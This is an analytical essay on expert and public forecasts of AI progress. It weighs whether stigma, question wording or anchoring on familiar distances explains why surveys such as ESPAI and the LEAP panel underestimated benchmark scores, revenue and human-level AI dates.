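Narrow forecasts can also attract ridicule. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon solve a major open problem in mathematics. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". A prediction about a famous mathematical problem is more dramatic than one about an exam score, and people outside the field are more likely to hear of it. Test scores are still the safest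 subject for an AI forecast, yet the forecasts for them were among the worst.

### The change after ChatGPT

The thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds combines two possible effects,

$$\Delta = E + R,$$

where $E$ is the number of years that new evidence accounts for and $R$ the number that comes from a weaker penalty. The surveys give only $\Delta$.

The next ESPAI round offers a rough comparison. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds were each about fourteen months apart. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, when AGI was already an ordinary subject, the HLMI date moved from 2047 to 2042, according to the second-hand figure. If the two intervals had brought equally strong evidence, new evidence would account for about five of the thirteen years by which the date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and something else would account for the remaining eight.

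But the evidence was almost certainly not equal. The first interval included ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the 2022 respondents had badly underestimated such systems. The 2024 respondents already knew what these models could do. People revise their forecasts when they are surprised, and later progress may have been just as fast but less surprising. Eight years is therefore not an estimate of the effect of stigma. It isn't a firm upper limit either, because the penalty could have kept weakening after October 2023.

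Forecasts can also move a long way even when the topic's respectability hardly changes. The Metaculus date moved 22 years earlier after GPT-3, though predicting AI soon on that site carries no professional penalty. A smaller example comes from a forecasting survey that the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, opened at the end of 2024. One question asked for the best score a year later on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The research group Epoch AI later found that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before o3 and around 10% above it afterwards. The forecasts rose because people had seen a new result, not because AI had become a more acceptable topic in those few weeks.

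Separating $E$ from $R$ properly would require a group that saw the same evidence but had never faced the penalty. If superforecasters had forecast the date of HLMI in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, the change in their forecasts would have provided an estimate of $E$, and any further change among researchers might have been $R$. The XPT could have provided the 2022 forecasts, but its participants stopped updating a month before ChatGPT was released.

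### Forecasts by people who openly expect AI soon

An easier question is whether forecasts were still too low once AGI had become respectable. The AI Digest survey is a good place to start because its 421 respondents had little reason to hide an early date. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. About three-quarters had some experience of AI, usually five years or less. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

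| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
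| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They overestimated the companies' secrecy, an error unrelated to a fear of sounding foolish.

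Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did contain it, very close to the intended 80%. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result by six points, so the share for that benchmark may be slightly wrong. Only a minority of respondents gave ranges, and they were probably the more careful ones.

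This record is much better than the Hypermind forecasters' record in 2021, as we would expect if people forecast better without stigma. But the AI Digest respondents also followed AI closely and had watched several years of rapid progress. The best check is to compare respondents within the survey. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were no worse at judging how fast AI was improving. They forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected HLMI sooner, though the difference was well within chance. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect HLMI late if she doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters.

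The same respondents did worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges included it. These respondents were among the AI optimists least embarrassed about their views, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half over a single year.

People who do not fear giving early dates can also err by predicting too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year's progress in the scenario takes sixteen months. Part of this error arose because the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. But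 they underestimated revenue. By Todd's figures, they had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest respondents are an unusual group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a broader panel, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP began in the summer of 2025, well after AGI had become a normal subject for companies and governments, so a penalty for early dates should have affected its answers less than those given in 2016 or 2022.

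In November and December 2025, the panel forecast AI models' scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast five years early. But the set contained only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two correct answers and 33% meant five. When the panel answered, the leading models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, which would make the error larger.

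The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results come from a survey it ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added a model from Anthropic on 8 May with a figure of 3.1 hours. The forecasts had therefore nearly come true before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

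Todd scored these and other forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment.

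Todd, a LEAP panelist, had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and his own were also often too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by that September it had scored 94%. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace did not last. He made an ordinary mistake about a trend, after he had already taken the social risk of arguing for early AGI.

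His ranking does not fit very well with the idea that academic AI research penalised people for forecasting early dates. Members of the public, who have no standing in the field to lose, were among the furthest off, while the experts, who had the most to lose from seeming gullible, came closer. Company leaders were closer still, but they have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, so their modest overestimates need not reflect better judgement.

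The most striking error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. An example would be one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which a mathematical institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the first months of LEAP, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet fully checked the proof, and doing so could take years. If it holds, the median ESPAI forecast, which researchers gave confidentially two years after ChatGPT's release, was nearly three decades too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

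Late dates for AGI have lasted too. In the spring of 2026 the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, an even chance overall requires

$$0.8 \times F = 0.5, \qquad F = 0.625,$$

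where $F$ is the probability of arrival by a given year if AGI does arrive before 2100. The experts' figures reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so they pass 62.5% at around 2057.

The demanding definition makes the date later. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists were also forecasting what most of the panel would say, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should give a later date than her own estimate. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement, had complained about a similar confusion. The institute had presented a forecast of how many panelists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as though it were the chance of that scenario, and it corrected the wording after the complaints.

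Current ridicule can't easily explain an AGI date in the 2050s, since heads of leading AI companies talk openly about AGI arriving within a few years. Stigma could still have an effect if experts absorbed a norm against early dates years ago and still hold it. Superforecasters provide a partial check on this because most of them never trained in the field, and their AGI date is only three years earlier than the experts'.

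The superforecasters have also been changing their minds faster than the experts. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20. In 2022 the superforecasters were much more sceptical of AI progress than the experts, but by 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the date the median expert gave.

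## Question wording and loosely defined milestones

AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how a survey words the question. The largest difference in the ESPAI comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks, which makes the 50% date about seventy years later. Some of the lateness that people attribute to stigma may therefore come from the wording.

### Tasks and occupations

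In each round, the organisers asked most respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and a smaller random group about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations. Grace and colleagues report a gap of more than sixty years between the two forecasts in all three rounds up to 2023.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
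|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

The 10% dates are much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL in the 2023 round. Both groups thought machines might reach the milestone they were asked about fairly soon, but they disagreed about how long it could take otherwise.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues listed the two questions as different ways of asking about HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI:

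$$T_{\text{FAOL}} \le T_{\text{HLMI}}.$$

It could even arrive earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Respondents put it several decades later.

One reply is that an occupation involves more than its tasks. A surgeon operates on people, but she also decides whether to operate, calms frightened patients and answers for mistakes. Someone who thinks of "tasks" as separate pieces of work, like the items in a benchmark, could expect machines to do each piece long before a machine can hold the job. Read literally, the survey's wording makes deciding whether to operate a task too, and HLMI requires machines to do every task. But respondents may not have read it that way. If they didn't, the FAOL date may be closer to their view of human-level AI in the full sense, and the much-quoted HLMI date is too early as a summary of their views.

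In the 2016 survey, the very late dates began with the question about AI research, before respondents reached the one about all jobs. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before giving one for FAOL. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia said it would take 109 years to automate AI research but 104 to automate all jobs, which is impossible because AI research is a job. The five-year difference may be noise, but a similar group had put HLMI only 30 years away.

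### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question could have allowed for a disaster that stops AI research.

The published curves make it unlikely that this is the main cause. Suppose respondents to the FAOL question held the same views as the others but thought there was a probability $d$ that a disaster would prevent automation altogether. Their forecast would then be

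$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) = (1-d)\,F_{\text{HLMI}}(t).$$

In the 2023 data, the HLMI curve reaches about 80% around the year in which the FAOL curve reaches 50%. For fear of a disaster to explain this gap, $1-d$ would have to be about 0.62, which means a 38% chance of a disaster. The same $d$ would give FAOL a chance of about one in three by 2051, but respondents gave it only 20%. Even an implausibly high chance of disaster therefore fits the curves badly.

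The lead-up to the FAOL question is a more promising cause. Besides asking about the four jobs, the organisers asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers in 2023 were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. Respondents had thus just thought of a very hard case, often close to their own work, before they gave a date for all occupations. The organisers did not ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task.

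Some respondents may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues suspect that people thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or gave a date for when employers would actually replace workers. The survey's instructions expressly ruled out the second reading, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models wrote most of that review's first draft, and human researchers checked it. If those researchers missed the mistake, a respondent hurrying through the survey could easily have made it too.

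In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that respondents' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI answers show no such split. Respondents could have read the FAOL question in two different ways, or they could really disagree about automating the last few jobs.

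Many respondents may also have had no settled view for the wording to distort. Alexander compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting gays serve in the military than letting homosexuals serve. He thinks respondents formed an opinion on the spot, and that a slightly friendlier or more frightening word changed it. In the 2016 ESPAI, a third of those asked had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, while 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal. If unformed opinions caused the gap, it should be much smaller among people who had thought a lot about the subject.

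The choice between the two questions also affects which date the public hears. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If stigma governed which date people repeat, we would expect them to prefer the FAOL date, 2116. But seven papers are very few, and some of them are about catastrophic risk from AI, so their writers had a reason to quote the earlier date. Adamczewski recommends giving the two questions equal weight. With his preferred method, which also combines respondents' answers differently, the 50% date is 2073.

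### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Wording affects forecasts even when the event stays the same. The ESPAI's two question formats, fixed probabilities and fixed years, should produce the same forecast.

Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20. Asked when the chance will reach 50%, she should say 20 years. Asked for the chance within 20 years, she should say 50%. Both answers describe the same point on her curve,

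$$F(20) = 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F^{-1}(0.5) = 20.$$

Adamczewski's tables of the 2023 answers show that the two halves disagreed on average, although they should have agreed because the organisers assigned the formats at random.

| Probability given in the question | Median answer | Years given in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
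| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The median answer was 20 years for even odds in the first format, but in the second format the median did not reach even odds until 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged the curves, which gave 17 years for the first format and 34 for the second. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that the fixed-probability format gave waits 57% shorter, and the regression in the 2016 paper implies waits about 29% shorter.

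Stigma is a poor explanation for this difference, because the difference appears in every ESPAI question about dates, including harmless ones. In Alexander's example from 2016, respondents who named a year gave AI a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes by 2020, while those who gave a probability put the same chance on 2026. Psychologists had already documented the same effect in other kinds of forecasting.

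Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the ESPAI gives them equal weight. If the fixed-probability answers are closer to what researchers believe, the 2023 date should be 2040 instead of 2047. The format of half the questionnaires would then account for seven years of apparent lateness, almost as much as the eight years of shading in the earlier illustrative model, without any researcher hiding a belief.

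### Milestones without an agreed test

The problem with the narrower milestones is different: people can disagree about whether AI has reached them. A five-kilometre race between a robot and the fastest runners has a clear result, but the survey also asked when AI would give "good answers" to questions with no definite answer, and when it would handle phone banking without annoying customers more than human staff do. Alexander, who graded the forecasts, says it is hard and subjective to decide exactly when AI first achieved something.

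Loosely defined milestones can make forecasts look too late. If a respondent has a demanding standard in mind and the grader applies an easier one, the milestone will seem to arrive early even if the respondent was right about the technology.

A strict grader could refuse to count three of the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT in 2022. The full text of the two questions about answering factual queries requires a system to find the answers on the internet and do better than an expert who also has internet access, but ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI released it. The sorting milestone requires a system to learn to sort long lists without being given the form of the solution, but ChatGPT had trained on text that describes sorting methods.

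For the two factual milestones, the missing web search barely changes the size of the error. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and the 2022 panel's median dates for those milestones were 2026 or 2027. Most of that gap would close only if a grader insisted on the comparison with an expert. The sorting milestone is harder to settle, because a model that has read about a method may still have to learn how to apply it.

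Forecasts of exact test scores avoid this difficulty because no one has to judge whether a loosely defined milestone was met. The paid forecasters in 2021 still greatly underestimated the best MATH score, and generous grading can't explain that error.

### Milestones that AI had already reached

In 2022 the panel gave future dates for things AI had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. According to Alexander, all three judges who assessed the milestone agreed that this counted as playing well enough to win the World Series. The panel's median date for that milestone was 2027. By his grading, AI had also learned to sort unfamiliar images and write simple Python programs by 2021, but the panel put both at 2025.

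AI Impacts kept these questions so that the survey would match the 2016 version. Some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask when AI will do something it has already done, and so looked for a harder meaning. The poker question leaves little room for one, since it is about skill and does not require a program to enter the tournament. The Python question leaves more room because it specifies that the system should receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, whereas the language models of 2021 had been trained on a lot of finished code.

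Alexander tests the trick-question explanation against the ChatGPT milestones. AI had not yet reached those when the survey went out, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick, but they still put them years away. He concludes that the odd questions were not the main problem. The panel could clearly make large errors without a trick question, but the two sets of errors may have had different causes. A researcher might have failed to foresee ChatGPT and, separately, never have heard of Pluribus.

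Carelessness played some part. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants (about 7%) rated a milestone less likely to have been reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Others typed a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years. The analysts removed or corrected these answers. But scattered mistakes by a small minority cannot move a median from "already done" to five years away. Most of those asked about poker must either not have known about Pluribus or not have accepted that it met the milestone.

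Ignorance seems the better explanation for the poker forecast, and a strict reading of the question is at least as good an explanation for the Python one. Neither explanation involves stigma. Researchers would not lose standing by acknowledging a published result about a card game, yet their median forecast for poker was eight years after the event.

### The dispute over the expert panel's scenarios

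A 2025 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, also had a wording problem. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each as the best match for what had happened. On average, they answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

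In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected to the survey's scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard argued that this made rapid progress look normal and might have influenced the answers. One of the report's authors replied that panelists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand.

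Bouchard cited a 2023 survey about human extinction by the same institute to show how much wording can matter. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. The respondents were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might be less sensitive to such examples because of their expertise.

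The institute's description of the result contained a clearer error. A blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished the chance of rapid progress from the chance that most panelists will report it, and both of these from the share of panelists who will report it. The institute had asked for the share. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and the panel has 57 members. She expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 to choose it by mistake if it isn't. Her best estimate of the number is

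$$0.23 \times 49 + 0.77 \times 13 \approx 21,$$

or 37% of the panel. Reading that as her chance of rapid progress would overstate it by 14 percentage points.

The institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel by saying that it could score such answers in 2030, whereas people might still disagree about which scenario had come true. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on other evidence too. titotal accepted that the criticism covered only one of 18 questions, but doubted that the corrected figure could be interpreted. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, said he had misunderstood the question, and others had probably done the same.

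In the example, the confusion makes experts seem to expect faster progress than they do. Poor wording can therefore shift a forecast earlier or later, so it is not a general explanation for late dates.

### Wording, stigma and the size of the gap

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023 is more than five times the 13-year revision of the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, and far larger than any hypothetical stigma effect considered so far. It is therefore risky to treat either date as a precise record of what researchers believed. But differences between questions cannot explain why the HLMI date moved, because the organisers kept that question's wording almost constant. Even the format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that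 people with similar training and the same data disagree widely even when they use the same definition.

Stigma could contribute to the gap only if it affected the two questions differently. HLMI is the closer of the two to AGI as people usually discuss it, so a stigma against talking about AGI should delay the HLMI date more and narrow the gap. Stigma would widen the gap only if researchers were more reluctant to predict the end of human jobs than the arrival of human-level machines. This is possible, since mass unemployment is an unwelcome subject, but the 2016 respondents put the automation of truck driving only 10 to 13 years away, depending on where they had studied, and retail sales 10 to 20. Although they gave their own job the latest date, they were willing to say that machines would soon be able to do the work of millions of people.

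Shading would also have to be very large. With the earlier model's weights, a respondent whose real estimate was 2047 would report 2116 only if she thought her colleagues regarded 2254 as the respectable date.

The regional figures from 2016 are also evidence against stigma. Respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away, compared with 30 for those who had studied in Asia. If fear of sounding naive caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL, the Asian group, which was more willing to give an early HLMI date, should have had a much smaller gap. Its gap was about 74 years, compared with about 95 for the North American group, but it was larger in proportion to the HLMI wait. The groups differ in many other ways, and some who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere.

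The proposed experiment with named and anonymous answers could measure any part that stigma does play, if the organisers also assigned each respondent at random to one of the two questions. The effect of being named on the gap would be

$$D = (\text{FAOL}-\text{HLMI})_{\text{named}} - (\text{FAOL}-\text{HLMI})_{\text{anonymous}}.$$

A clearly positive $D$ would show that publicity widens the gap. The organisers could also ask some people what they expect their colleagues to say, a method survey researchers use when a direct answer might be embarrassing.

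It would be easier to test the ordinary explanations first. Another random group could answer the HLMI question after estimating when the same four jobs would be automated and naming the occupation that would be last. If their HLMI date moved most of the way to the FAOL date, those earlier questions would explain most of the gap. Asking respondents afterward whether they had forecast feasibility or adoption would show how many had misread the survey.

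## Anchoring on familiar distances

Respondents who haven't worked out when AI will do something still have to give a number. They may choose a distance that sounds right, such as "a few years" for a problem that seems nearly solved or "thirty years" for a very hard one. The ESPAI encourages this because both of its question formats use years from now rather than calendar dates. If people choose distances by habit, the predicted date moves later with each survey because the distance stays the same.

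### Platt's law

The best-known version of this idea is Platt's law, according to which human-level AI is always about thirty years away. The name comes from a remark by the writer Charles Platt, which the science-fiction author Vinge (1993) reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. After predicting machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, Vinge acknowledged Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid the same charge, Vinge named calendar years and said he would be surprised if such machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based his thirty years on a trend in computer hardware, so a forecast can match the law without coming from habit.

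Platt was complaining about forecasts that were too early. More recent writers use the law to criticise forecasts they think are too late. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, complained that thirty years still sounded reasonable to forecasters in 2020, when Cotra's report put transformative AI about that far away. Both complaints could be right. If people always say $d$ years, a forecast made in year $Y$ of an event that happens in year $T$ misses by

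$$(Y + d) - T$$

years, with a negative result meaning too early. The result rises by one each year, so the same habit makes forecasts too early at first and too late as the event approaches.

Alexander uses this to explain why the 2022 ESPAI panel did so much worse than the 2016 panel. Suppose people tend to guess six years for a problem that seems hard but not impossible, and AI solves the problem in 2023. People asked in 2016 would guess 2022 and be off by one year, while people asked in 2022 would guess 2028 and be off by five. This difference could arise even if both groups faced the same penalty and were equally well informed.

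The historical record fits Platt's law only loosely. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, participants looked at a plot of public predictions collected by AI Impacts. Good data was scarce before 1994, but since then the median prediction seemed to be about 35 years away. One participant thought this was close enough for a half-joking law. But the people making predictions changed over time, and the median can stay stable even when individual predictions vary widely. MIRI quotes a sceptic for whom "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable than several decades.

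Surveys fit the law less well. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys of when human-level AI would arrive, the first published in 1972. They report that every combined forecast fell after 2030. If that includes the first survey, its respondents expected human-level AI to be at least 58 years away. Most of the forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. The dates moved later, as they would if people were anchoring on a distance from the present.

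Some forecasters did not keep their predictions a fixed number of years away. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected a $1,000 computer to match the processing power of a human brain by 2030. Ten years later he moved the date to the 2020s. Cotra's forecast went from about 30 years away in 2020 to 18 years away in 2022.

### Testing for a receding date

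Alexander's test compares forecasts of the same event made at different times. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the dates that people give in years $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the rate at which the date recedes is

$$\rho = \frac{D_2 - D_1}{Y_2 - Y_1}.$$

The value of $\rho$ is 1 for people who always give the same distance and about 0 for people with a fixed view of the evidence. Good news about AI makes it negative.

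A high $\rho$ doesn't prove that people are anchoring. Someone might believe that human-level AI depends on a breakthrough with a 2.3% chance of happening each year. Her reasoning is consistent, but her even-odds date stays thirty years away however long she has waited.

Even without that belief, a forecaster should move her date somewhat later when an event fails to happen. In 2016 the typical respondent who named years for a US Top 40 song gave AI a 10% chance within five years, 50% within ten and 90% within twenty. A smooth curve through these points (a lognormal) gives a 17% chance within six years. If six years pass without such a song, the forecaster should rule out that 17%. Her new even-odds date splits the remaining 83% in half, so it falls where the original curve reaches about 59%. That is 11.25 years after 2016, 15 months later than her original date. The shift comes only from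 ruling out the first six years.

### Three years in six

Alexander applied the test to the 32 ESPAI milestones. Between 2016 and 2022 the median date moved three years later, giving a $\rho$ of 0.5. He describes this as about halfway between a fixed date and Platt's law. The mean shift was only about one year, because three milestones moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

However, hardly any milestones moved by three years. Fifteen moved later by four years or more, and another fifteen either moved later by two years or less or moved earlier. The table groups the milestones by the date the 2016 panel gave, using medians from Alexander's figures.

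| 2016 panel's date | Milestones | Distance in 2016 | Distance in 2022 | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 9 | 5 years | 5 years | 5.5 years later |
| 2023–2026 | 19 | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years later |
| 2036 or after | 4 | 32.5 years | 10 years | 19 years earlier |

The nine nearest milestones were about five years away in both surveys, so they look most like anchoring. But by the second survey their original dates had passed or were about to pass, so anyone who thought AI had not yet reached them had to give a later date. If a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached within five years and a 90% chance within ten, then by the same calculation as before, six years without success should move its date about three years later, leaving it two years away. The 2022 panel put the nine milestones about five years away. Anchoring could explain the three-year difference,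 but so could disappointment with progress in games and robotics, since five of the nine milestones were in those fields.

For the 23 milestones whose forecast dates were still ahead in 2022, the dates moved later by a median of one year over six years. A shift of about that size is justified by the fact that the milestones had not yet happened, so Alexander's three-year figure comes largely from milestones whose forecast dates had already passed.

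Alexander also says that both panels put the hardest-sounding tasks about 50 years away, but his table does not support this. The 2016 panel put the furthest milestone, proving publishable theorems, 50 years away, and the 2022 panel put it 15 years away.

The panels did favour round numbers. In 2022, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly five or ten years away. The most common distance was ten years in 2016 and five in 2022, so respondents were at least choosing different round numbers. Rounding also makes the test less precise. Someone who expected a milestone in 2026 both times would have put it ten years away in 2016 and four in 2022, but she might round the four to "five" and appear to have moved her date by a year.

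These comparisons use different people and small samples. For the milestones that Zhang and colleagues list, each 2016 median is based on years named by between 10 and 26 people. Chance alone would make some of the earliest 2016 dates move later and some of the latest move earlier. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, even though they asked when AI would achieve each one publicly, a harder standard than feasibility. They combined the answers differently from Alexander, which may partly explain why their results disagree with his.

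### The distance to human-level AI

The HLMI forecasts give a different result, because the date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 rounds:

$$\rho = \frac{2060 - 2061}{2022 - 2016} \approx -0.17.$$

The distance had shrunk from 45 years to 38 by 2022. If respondents had kept to 45 years, the 2022 date would have been 2067. In 2023 the date was 2047, 24 years away, and the second-hand figure for 2024 was 2042, 18 years away. No round produced a distance of thirty years.

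Unlike with the nearer milestones, the fact that HLMI had not arrived gave forecasters little reason to change their dates. In Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis, the 2016 respondents gave it only a 2% chance of arriving by 2025. Ruling out arrival by then moves the date at which its probability reaches 50% by less than a year. A group whose view of the evidence had not changed would therefore have given almost the same date in 2022, as the respondents did.

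Individuals could have kept placing HLMI the same number of years away even though the combined date held steady, because the group's membership changed. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had answered in 2016. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. Replacing about 16% of all respondents, taken from the North American group, with people from the Asian group would lower a simple average by seven years, enough to hide the effect of anchoring completely. It is not known whether the mix changed that much.

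Good news about AI could hide anchoring too. In the earlier model of shading, suppose that what a respondent's colleagues respect is a distance of $d$ years, so that the respectable date in year $Y$ is $Y + d$. If her own date is $m$, she reports

$$r = \frac{m + k(Y + d)}{1 + k},$$

where $k$ is the weight she puts on the respectable date. If her own date stays the same, the date she reports moves later by $k/(1+k)$ years per year. With $k$ at 0.5, that is two years in six. For the reported date to come forward by one year, as the HLMI date did, her own date would have to come forward by 4.5 years. The fall in distance after 2022 is harder to reconcile with a strong habit. People who simply wrote down a customary distance would have given 2061 in 2023.

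### The people who answered twice

Forty-nine people answered both the 2016 survey and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, so comparing their answers avoids the problem of changing membership. Their combined date moved 14 years later in a little over three years, which gives a $\rho$ of about 4, far more than anchoring on a distance would produce. However, the shift was not statistically significant, and the combined date hides a disagreement between the two question formats.

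The 27 people who named years gave the following median answers.

| Chance of HLMI | 2016 answer | 2019 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 47 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 97 years | 100 years |

The 2016 figures are each three short of a round number, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues counted both sets of answers from 2019. If so, the group answered 20, 50 and 100 years in 2016 and 20, 40 and 100 in 2019. Two of the three distances did not change, as anchoring predicts, but the widely quoted 50% date moved earlier.

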